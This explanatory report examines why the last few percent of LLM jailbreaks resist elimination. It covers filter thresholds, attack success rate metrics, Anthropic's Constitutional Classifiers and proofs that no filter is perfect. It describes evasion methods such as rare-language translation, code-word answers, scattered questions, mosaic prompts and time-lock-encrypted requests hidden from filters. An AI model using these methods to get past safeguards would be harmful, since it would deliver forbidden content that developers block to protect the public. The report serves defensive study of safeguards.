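# Why the last few percent of jailbreaks are hard to eliminate: filters, rare failures and adaptive attackers

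## What jailbreaks, filters and attack success rates are

Large language models can generate text that the companies offering them forbid, such as working malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce such text anyway. Developers guard against jailbreaks mainly by training the model to refuse and by adding filters, which are separate classifiers that check requests or answers and block the ones they classify as harmful.

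Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without filters and 4.4% of the time with the company's first filters of this type. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which deals with the safeguards on one of its strongest models, calls it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. This report examines the claim that a filter can cut successful attacks from most attempts to a few percent, but that the last few percent are hard to eliminate. What these percentages mean depends on what is being counted, and people count in several incompatible ways.

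### The layers a request passes through

Safeguards sit at several points on the path from request to answer, and each works with different information.

The input filter checks each request before it reaches the model and can block it, in which case the model never generates an answer. The filter can't take into account what the model would have answered, and it handles disguised requests poorly.

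A request that gets past the input filter reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers do this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on selected examples, until it declines such requests on its own. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse, and refusing adds almost nothing to the running cost. For reasons like these, fine-tuning is among the most common defences, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). But the same model has also learned to be helpful and follow instructions, and many attacks exploit that.

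Next, an output filter checks the answer before the user gets it. The filter can catch an answer that openly states something forbidden, even if the request was disguised. But an answer in code words can look harmless to a filter that checks only the answer, so some newer filters check the question and answer together. When a filter fires, the user usually gets a refusal, but on Fable 5, Anthropic passes the blocked request to a less capable model.

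Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, measured the two filtering stages separately, using 417 harmful requests and ten known attacks. One attack, CodeChameleon, disguises the request as an encrypted programming task. When it was used against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of the disguised requests and 24% of the answers, and 76% of cases passed both checks. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, flagged 56% of the requests and 61% of the answers, and let 20% of cases through. Even with no filter, however, the attack drew a harmful answer for only 38% of the requests, so many of the cases that passed must not have contained a harmful answer.

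For this reason, Xin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it passes both filters and produces a harmful answer. They suggest that earlier studies, which tested the bare model, may have overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice, since nearly every attack could be detected by at least one of the filters they tried. This result is weaker than it may sound, because a real service runs one or two filters chosen in advance and cannot switch to whichever one suits the attack.

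The last layer is offline monitoring, which reviews conversations after they happen, too late to take back an answer. Anthropic lists it among its safeguards, along with access controls, which limit who may use a model. Because monitoring can compare many conversations, it may pick up an account that has sent five hundred variants of one request, a pattern that a filter judging each exchange separately would miss. The developer can then close the account or use the successful attempts to improve the filters.

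### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

Jailbreaks vary a lot in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour. In June 2026, for example, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the flaw. The US government imposed export controls after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic then tested weaker models, found that they could do the same things, and classed the jailbreak as minor. The company had an interest in that verdict, but it was at least sensible to check what the attacker had gained that was not already available elsewhere.

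A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing of leading models, Davies links universal jailbreaks to harmful processes that take many interactions with a model. Somebody trying to build a weapon has dozens of questions and runs into new ones along the way, so a jailbreak that works for only one question is much less useful than one that gets the model's help with the whole project. Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks, which a low success rate on single questions does not by itself rule out.

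Prompt injection is a related attack in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The user is often the victim of this attack, rather than the attacker as in an ordinary jailbreak, and may, for example, have only asked for a summary of their inbox. The hidden text may itself contain a jailbreak, which an input filter will miss if it checks only what the user typed.

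Red teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its failures. The term comes from military exercises, according to the Association for Computational Linguistics tutorial *LLM Security* (2025), and reached AI through computer security. Red teaming can be informal. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian model and collected 1,364 conversations. Some red teaming aims only to show that a failure exists, which takes only one example, but measuring how often a system fails is much harder.

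### What an attack success rate counts

The usual number is the attack success rate, or ASR. It is a fraction, and both of its parts cause trouble.

The numerator of an attack success rate is the number of answers that a judge, which may be a model, a rule or a person, counts as successes. Xu and colleagues note that the judge should compare each answer with the original forbidden request, because the disguised version may no longer resemble what the attacker wants. Judges can disagree widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tried eight attacks on three small models, with 50 requests per model. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under a rule that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model scored the answers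 for how specific and convincing they were. The rule had counted answers that merely translated the request back into English, which made up 31 of the 50 final answers on one of the models.

The denominator can be attempts or requests. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of automated red teaming, divides successful attacks by all attacks attempted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreak studies more often report the share of attackers' goals that were met, which makes the name "attack success rate" misleading. Suppose a tester sends five forbidden requests ten times each, and a judge marks every answer:

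| Request | Successes in 10 attempts | At least one success? | Success every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes | yes |
| B | 1 | yes | no |
| C | 1 | yes | no |
| D | 0 | no | no |
| E | 0 | no | no |
| **Rate** | **12 of 50 attempts: 24%** | **3 of 5 requests: 60%** | **1 of 5 requests: 20%** |

All three rates describe the same log. The 60% is ASR@10. In general, ASR@k is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when attempt j on request i succeeds and 0 when it fails, then for n requests

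ASR@k = (1/n) · Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ).

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it as the expected value of this quantity. They note that "ASR" with no suffix usually means ASR@1, one attempt per request. Because every request here gets the same number of attempts, the per-attempt rate of 24% is an estimate of ASR@1. The strict count in the last column uses the minimum instead of the maximum. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses this count to identify which jailbreaks work reliably, which matters more to researchers than to an attacker who needs only one good answer.

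Some published comparisons mix up these counts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, and 31% for a rival method that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. The 89% came from generating 392 answers per request and picking the most promising, while the 31% came from one answer per request. Even if each try has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. The new method may still be better, but this comparison does not establish that.

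The residual rate is the attack success rate that remains once the filters are on, so it has all the same ambiguities. Anthropic describes its drop from 86% to 4.4% as blocking 95% of attacks, which suggests that it counted attacks rather than attackers or topics. For a list of 100 forbidden requests, a residual rate of 4% per attempt could mean that four requests succeed every time and the other 96 never do, in which case repeated attempts don't help an attacker. It could also mean that each request succeeds on 4% of attempts, in which case nearly all of them will have succeeded at least once after a hundred tries each.

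### Two different tails

People who write about the last few percent of jailbreaks often use "tail" to mean one of two things. In a large grid with a row for each forbidden request and a column for each kind of attack, each cell would hold the chance that one attempt at that request with that attack succeeds.

The tail of attacks, along the top of the grid, consists of the many rare kinds of attack that each work occasionally. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gathered jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations with chatbots, which formed 5,700 clusters according to the ACL tutorial. The most common tactic, a fictitious scenario, had a share of 15.5%, and ten of the fifteen most common had less than 5% each. Coarser schemes have far fewer categories. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry test, sorts jailbreaks that need only one message into seventeen mechanisms, and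 Giarrusso and colleagues use seven families. They also observe that attackers often combine techniques, so a short list of techniques can still produce a very long list of attacks.

Counts like these measure how often people try a tactic, not how often it works. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is more useful for success rates. Against Llama 2, and under the stricter judge, three of their eight attacks never worked, and the other five worked on between 2% and 30% of the requests. A defender facing a tail of attacks sees roughly this pattern, with few attacks that work dependably and many that work occasionally. Attacks continue because a developer who blocks the popular techniques still faces the unpopular ones. Scale makes this worse. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a deployment serving a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query.

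The tail of requests, which runs down the side of the grid, is the set of forbidden requests on which any single attempt almost never succeeds. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied records of repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts against models that included Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. Success rates on a single attempt varied from prompt to prompt, and a small fraction of prompts had rates so near zero that they still failed after a great many tries. These prompts lower the average, so ASR@k climbs more slowly than it would if every prompt were equally hard. Only Llama 3 8B had no such tail. Every prompt succeeded against it within the budget of attempts, and its ASR@k rose much faster than that of the other models.

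The tail of requests that rarely succeed therefore slows the attacker down, and a defender should want it to be as heavy as possible. How much it slows an attacker depends on their goal. An attacker who would accept any forbidden answer can drop the requests that keep failing and switch to an easy one, but one who needs a particular answer may be stuck with a request that fails a hundred thousand times in a row.

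Feng and colleagues stress that their estimates of how success rates vary across requests hold only for a particular combination of requests, attacker, model and judge. A request that almost never succeeds with one kind of attack may succeed easily with another. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Vicuna, another of their small models, translation into rare languages worked on only 6% of the requests, while persuasive rewording worked on all of them, counting the best of five versions.

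## Why every filter lets some harmful requests through

A filter computes a score for each request or answer, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold the developer chooses. In practice, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. A threshold low enough to catch the most innocent-looking harmful requests also blocks harmless requests that look worse. A harmless request that the filter blocks is called a false positive.

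### The price of catching a few more

Harmful requests are rare, which makes the trade much worse than the percentages suggest. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and its developer is choosing between two thresholds. The numbers are invented for illustration:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 5% |
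| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked, in number | about 50,000 | about 500,000 |

The lower threshold stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 450,000 more harmless ones, or about 50,000 for each additional harmful one it stops. Even at the higher threshold, about 49 of every 50 blocked requests are harmless.

Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much damage a miss does. If missing a harmful request does damage H and blocking a harmless one does damage C, then blocking a request that has probability p of being harmful makes sense when p·H > (1 − p)·C, or p > C/(C + H). H is small for help with a rude poem and enormous for help with a biological weapon, so a developer can justify blocking weapon-related requests that are very probably innocent. But as long as C is above zero, the developer should let through requests whose p is below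 C/(C + H), and a few of those will be harmful.

A better filter can block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones at the same time, because some of the overlap between the two is classification error. The rest comes from requests that harmless and harmful users would write in the same words. Someone who asks a model to find the security flaws in a piece of software may own the software or may be about to attack it. No filter that reads only the text can tell these two people apart, however well the developer trains it.

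Xin and colleagues measured how well filters distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic. They paired each of their 417 harmful requests with a harmless counterpart, and tested filters on both without any jailbreak. OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model that they used as a filter, caught 99% of the harmful requests and blocked 14% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard caught 96% and blocked 6%, and OpenAI's moderation filter caught 77% and blocked 5%. The harmless requests that were blocked included a tutorial on the recent history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust. These false positive rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, since every harmless request closely resembled a harmful one. The differences between filters also reflect both their thresholds and their quality. InjecGuard, another filter in the study, blocked 6% of the harmless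 requests, the same as Llama Guard, but caught only 47% of the harmful ones.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Developers sometimes set the threshold low deliberately. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters block some requests that the company expects to be harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Anthropic calls this band of blocked requests a "safety margin". It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that this would annoy more users. It also passes requests blocked on Fable 5 to a less capable model, which makes a false positive less disruptive. This lowers C, which justifies a lower threshold.

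Because of this margin, an attacker who gets a request slightly past the filter may get only a harmless answer. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 in this minor category. An attack success rate that counts every answer the filter was meant to block will therefore overstate the harm. But the developer decides where the margin ends, and can be tempted to decide this after seeing an embarrassing jailbreak. The category would be more convincing if developers published its boundaries beforehand.

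Widening a filter to catch more harmful requests also makes it block more harmless ones. After the Amazon report that led to the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### How Anthropic trains its filters

The best-documented filters of this kind are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), designed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are based on a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. The allowed list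 matters because a filter trained only on what to block tends to block harmless content on related topics too.

Language models write most of the training data. Sharma and colleagues take a model trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse, and have it write requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them. They create more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use automated red teaming, in which a model is given descriptions of known techniques and asked to write new attacks. To keep false positives low, they add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate new data without waiting for enough real attacks to learn from.

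Sharma and colleagues then fine-tune two language models on these data, one to filter requests and one to filter answers. Because the user reads the answer as it is being written, the output filter produces a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word) for how likely the whole answer is to turn out harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually shift from judging each token's score separately to judging this running maximum. Stopping early limits the damage from a harmful answer, but it also gives a long harmless answer thousands of chances to set off the filter by accident.

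Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives, then tried many combinations of thresholds for the two filters and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. The number of missed jailbreaks therefore depended on how many false positives they would tolerate. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the share of harmless requests blocked. The limit was 5% for single-turn WildChat requests and 5 added percentage points on OR-Bench, a test made of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

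An early prototype without such limits refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a commercial product. It held up well when Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it, but some attacks still succeeded. On a random tenth of the prompts from that exercise, the attack success rate was 14% for the model with only its refusal training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters.

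### The automated test

The drop from 86% to 4.4% comes from a later version of the filters, whose narrower constitution covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic sent 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the filters, according to its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary with the same title as the paper. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks and some designed to get around filters. All of them sought answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons.

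Some of these prompts used the same disguises as the training data, which would have made the test too easy. Sharma and colleagues therefore set apart 5,681 attempts whose techniques did not appear in the training data, and report that the filters kept success on held-out attempts like these below 5%. An attempt counted as a success if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics an unrestricted model would cover, including at least two harmful ones, and a language model confirmed that the answer addressed the original question. That is a fairly low bar, so some successes may have been of little use to an attacker.

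The starting figure of 86% comes from a concentrated set of attacks. Sharma and colleagues had removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model with no refusal training, so each remaining attack was known to work on at least one model. The prompts from the prototype exercise succeeded only 14% of the time against an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without filters, partly because many of the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them through. The filters' 95% block rate therefore applies to the concentrated set, and is weak evidence of what share of attempts on a public service would succeed.

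The filters' drawbacks were modest. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the filters added 23.7% to the cost of computing an answer. If the 0.38 points are accurate, a service with 10 million conversations would refuse 38,000 more, so the invented example above is fairly realistic.

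Filters that cover more topics refuse more requests. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improved method to the broader constitution, which included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filter refused about 1.74% of real traffic. They also found that filters caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate when the filter model was larger or trained on more data, and generally when the training examples included more kinds of disguise. A developer can therefore reduce the overlap by using more computing power, up to a limit that nobody has located.

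### The 2026 successor

Further testing of the original design revealed two weaknesses, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Users could scatter a forbidden question through a longer, harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it, or they could get the model to answer in metaphors or substitute words. Both attacks exploit the fact that separate filters check the request and the answer, and neither checks the two together.

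Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks each part of the answer together with the request that led to it. This caught more attacks but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a filter that needs less compute in front of it and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the exchange classifier. Such a cascade eases the threshold trade-off, because a false positive at the first stage uses only a little extra computing time and the user never notices it. The developer can therefore set the first threshold very low and leave the final decision to the better filter. But a cascade can't catch a harmful exchange that scores below the first threshold, because the better filter never receives it.

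In the final version the first stage is a linear probe, which takes the numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer (its activations), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. This costs almost nothing, because the model has done the hard work already. To avoid stopping an answer because of one odd token, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on an average over 16 tokens. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two:

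final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red teaming, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe alone, using all the model's layers, let through about 1.4% of these attacks, and the combination did better than either part. However, the set of attacks was fixed, and nobody had designed them to get past the probe.

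For the full systems Cunningham and colleagues relied on human red teamers, who tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions with a single technique. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. They compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost of the filters | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
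|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, which adds roughly 1% to the computing power used by the model itself. During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on by the probe ended in a refusal.

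The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. Red teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old design. At the old rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average, and if the attempts were independent, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. The improvement is plausible, and the new design fixes known weaknesses, but these results are not enough to establish it. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning a single technique that got answers to all eight questions in half the detail. However, experts working outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

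Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that claim is the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points, which came from a small sample and a different constitution. The old design had a refusal rate of 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, so the drop from that version is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more traffic than the two-stage cascade without a probe.

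### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Both the 4.4% from 2025 and the results of Xin and colleagues come from static tests, in which researchers choose the attacks without regard to how the defence responds. Such tests are easy to repeat and allow fair comparisons because every filter faces the same attacks. A single successful attack is also enough to prove that a filter can be bypassed.

A static test may not accurately estimate the danger from real attackers, even when its result is statistically precise. With 5,681 attempts, the statistical uncertainty around a rate of 4.4% is only about half a percentage point either way, but that margin applies only to the attacks in the collection. An attacker does not pick from the collection at random, and someone who learns which few attempts got through has no reason to send the others.

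Xin and colleagues' finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak has a second limitation. One of their six filters was PromptGuard, a Meta model for spotting attacks in prompts. It caught close to 100% of the disguised requests in most of their tests, but it also flagged all 417 harmless requests. A filter that flags everything will catch every jailbreak, so PromptGuard's detections shouldn't count toward the finding.

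The result still holds, though less strongly, without PromptGuard. When o3 was used to filter attacks on the two commercial models in the study, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, it let through no more than 6% of cases for any attack, but it also blocked 14% of the harmless requests. On a set of multi-turn attacks, o3 took about seven seconds and cost just under one US cent per case, while Llama Guard took a few hundredths of a second. At that price, a company would pay $96,000 to check 10 million exchanges.

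Most of the attacks in the study had been developed against models without filters. One attack, called Adaptive because it adjusts to the model it targets, succeeded on 97% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo with no filter, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged all of the disguised requests. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and wraps it in a harmless-looking task, succeeded on 90% with no filter, and 32% of its cases passed the same moderation filter at both stages. Xin and colleagues conclude that attacks designed without regard for how suspicious they look are easy to catch. They add that a limited budget kept them from making many attempts. Their low pass rates are best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve, since the attacker can start with the same ten published attacks and then try something else.

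### Proofs that no filter can be perfect

Larger filters and better data might eventually eliminate the misses described so far. Several theorists have tried to prove that some misses will always remain. Their proofs concern different defences and depend on different assumptions, but they rule out a filter that stops every harmful request while still allowing the harmless ones. A filter could still stop every harmful request by blocking everything, but it would be useless.

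*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with requests and answers that contain computer programs. A filter that blocks malware has to work out what a program would do. By Rice's theorem (1953), this problem is undecidable, which means no procedure can solve it correctly for every program. To see why, suppose we take any program and add a malicious step at the end. The combined program is malicious only if the original part finishes, so a perfect malware filter could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

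Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory, whereas real requests have a maximum length. As with a safety margin, a filter can also block every program whose behaviour it can't establish, but this causes false positives. Antivirus software is useful despite having the same theoretical problem.

Their next argument does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a filter checks only answers, permitting some and forbidding others. A user can pair each of several forbidden texts with a permitted one, tell the model to give the permitted text in place of its forbidden partner, and then translate the answer back. Since the answer doesn't reveal which pairing the user chose, any permitted text might stand for a forbidden one, and a filter that has to be certain must permit everything or nothing.

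This proof assumes that the model can carry out any translation the user asks for, but real models become less accurate when they try. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that scatter the request and disguise the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may therefore get wrong instructions. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the proof also leaves out filters that check the answer together with the request. The exchange classifier is one of these filters, and it could in principle find the translation instructions in the request.

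Even a filter that judged every exchange correctly would be vulnerable to what Glukhov and colleagues call mosaic prompts, in which a user asks for the harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations. Ransomware, for instance, consists of functions that also occur in ordinary software, so a filter that looks at one conversation at a time has no grounds to block any of these requests. In the extreme case, a system that permits only two different answers could still leak any text, because the user can let one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1 and ask for the text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take about 24,000 conversations, which a monitoring team should notice.

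Mosaic prompts with larger pieces are more practical, but the attacker must know how to divide the task and combine the results. Someone who can do this for ransomware is already a fairly competent programmer. How much the model helps such a person depends on the task, and Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

### Rare behaviour and longer prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) claim in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training a model makes a bad behaviour very rare but does not remove it, some prompt will bring it out.

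They describe the model as a mixture of two text generators, a badly behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt changes these weights, because the model continues a text in the manner in which it began. Suppose that the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad generator, and that each such sentence is on average e^β times more likely under the bad generator than under the good one. After n sentences, the odds in favour of the bad generator have grown from about α to about α·e^(βn). They reach even odds when

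n ≈ (1/β) · log(1/α).

Because of the logarithm, making the behaviour much rarer makes the necessary prompt only slightly longer. For Meta's Llama models and behaviours such as disagreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. These values give the bad generator a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet it takes over after roughly one to six sentences. Making that weight a million times smaller would add at most about three sentences. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B, a prompt of around three sentences was enough, consistent with their estimate.

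The theorem assumes that the bad generator stays bad for any prompt, and that the two generators remain distinguishable at any text length. Real models do not come with two separable parts, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the model to behave badly and used it in their experiment. It is unclear whether the mixture describes a model's knowledge of nerve agents as accurately as it describes how politely the model behaves.

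The theorem also applies to a model without an input filter. The prompts in the proof consist of openly bad text, which input filters are good at catching. A related theorem in the same paper covers a setup closer to output filtering, in which the developer generates n answers each time and shows the user only the best-behaved one. The attacker's prompt then has to grow by (log n)/β sentences, which for a thousand answers and the values above is less than one and a half. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting the length of prompts could protect the model in theory. With numbers like these, however, the limit would have to be a few sentences, which would make the model useless for most work.

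### Filters that are weaker than the model

The proof closest to commercial practice is in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). Developers want filters that use much less compute than the model they guard. The paper shows that for some models, an attacker can use this difference to hide a harmful request from any such filter.

The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a locked message that anybody can open, but only after a set amount of computation. In this version, opening it means starting with a number r and squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, which gives r^(2^t) mod n. The number n is the product of two primes known only to the puzzle's maker, who can use them to take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not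 help. The attacker picks t so that the model has time to open the puzzle but the filter does not.

The locked message then has to look like an ordinary prompt. A program that writes harmless prompts uses random bits to choose between words. Ball and colleagues replace these bits with the puzzle and an encrypted forbidden request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the resulting prompt reads like a harmless one. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell these prompts from harmless ones, so if it lets nearly all harmless prompts through, it must let nearly all of these through as well.

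The conclusion depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard as cryptographers believe, and on there being many different harmless prompts. The larger assumption is that the model decodes and obeys such hidden messages. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does, but they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They also prove versions of the result that hold against filters that have much more computing power, but in these the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. A developer who filters its own model has presumably not built it to help attackers, but someone filtering a model from an untrusted supplier could not be so sure.

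Output filters do no better in Ball and colleagues' analysis, even with more computing power than the model, as long as harm is difficult to recognize. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in more general cryptographic terms and repeats the original's qualification that a filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognize. An openly written recipe for a nerve agent is probably easy to recognize. Ball and colleagues give a harder example, a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers, where the harm lies in consequences that a reader might not foresee.

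Anthropic's current filters only partly fit these assumptions. The second-stage classifier is smaller than the models it guards, as the theorem requires. But the probe uses the guarded model's activations, and Ball and colleagues' conclusion is about filters without access to the model's internals. If a model had to decode a hidden request before answering it, traces of the decoded request might appear in the activations. This is a reason to expect more from probes, though no one has proved they would catch such a request.

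### Existence is not a rate

The main objection to all these proofs is that they only cover the worst case. They show that a successful attack exists, but they don't show how many there are, how long it takes to find one or how good the answer will be. They are consistent with a filter that misses half of all harmful requests and with one that misses a single request in a trillion, so they cannot explain why Anthropic's filters let through 4.4% of a test collection when they might have let through 0.4%. The 4.4% comes from the overlap in scores and the choice of threshold, and it can keep falling without contradicting any of the proofs.

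Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real ones. Their example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain, through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The example supports taking the constructions seriously as warnings, but there are also theoretical attacks that nobody has managed to carry out.

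The theory has been better at predicting what kinds of attack will work. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues singled out two, getting the model to answer in a code that only the user can read and assembling a harmful answer from harmless pieces. In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported two similar weaknesses in Anthropic's filters. Attackers could disguise the model's answers or break a forbidden question into harmless-looking fragments.

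## Why blocking one attack leaves others open

When a developer learns of a jailbreak that gets past its filters, it can patch the system so that the attack stops working. The crudest patch is a rule, such as one that blocks any request containing a particular phrase. The developer can also collect examples of the attack and retrain the filter on them, or train the model to refuse them.

A patch has to block prompts that nobody has sent yet, because an attacker whose prompt is blocked can change a few words and try again. In experiments so far, patches generalise very well to new requests in a familiar disguise, less well to variations on the disguise, and poorly to the many attacks that work in some other way.

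### Learning from a single example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers put less effort into building a filter that withstands every attack and more into noticing new jailbreaks and patching them quickly. Attackers had publicly broken many defences within hours of release, which gave the researchers reason to be pessimistic about lasting ones.

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues ran six attack strategies against three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each with Llama Guard 2 as an input filter. One strategy, for example, put the forbidden request in code, and another led up to it gradually over several messages. The defence received as little as one successful example of each strategy. Because that is very little to train on, they had a language model write about a thousand imitations per strategy, covering many different forbidden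 requests.

They compared five patches built from this material. The first was a set of text-pattern rules that a language model wrote and checked against harmless requests. The second was retraining the filter, and the third was a small separate classifier. The fourth gave the filter the five most similar known attacks along with each new request. In the fifth, the system added a reminder to the end of the user's prompt.

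Retraining the filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new requests that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on variants missing from the training data. For an attack that had worked half the time, cuts of that size would leave success rates of 0.2% and 3.2%, so the variants would still succeed sixteen times as often.

The rules cut the success rate of the familiar versions more than fifteenfold, but they were much less effective against the variants. A pattern that matches text in one cipher is unlikely to match the same request in Morse code, one of the variants tested.

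Much of the benefit came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on copies of the single example, the average attack success rate across familiar and unfamiliar versions was 12%, compared with about 1.3% for the full set of imitations. Presumably a filter has to be trained on the same trick applied to many topics before it can recognize the trick regardless of topic.

Peng and colleagues adjusted the retrained filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been, so these results did not come from blocking more of everything. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly in the test. However, the harmless requests used for training and testing both came from WildChat, so the filter had been trained on similar requests.

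These results are impressive, but every "unfamiliar" attack was a variant of one of the six strategies the filter had already seen, so the experiment did not test a completely new strategy. Peng and colleagues had also fixed the variants in advance, and they warn that attackers who know how the patching works may design attacks around it. Their approach also requires the developer to recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and to accept the damage from the first few. They concede that this may be inadequate where a single answer could do serious harm.

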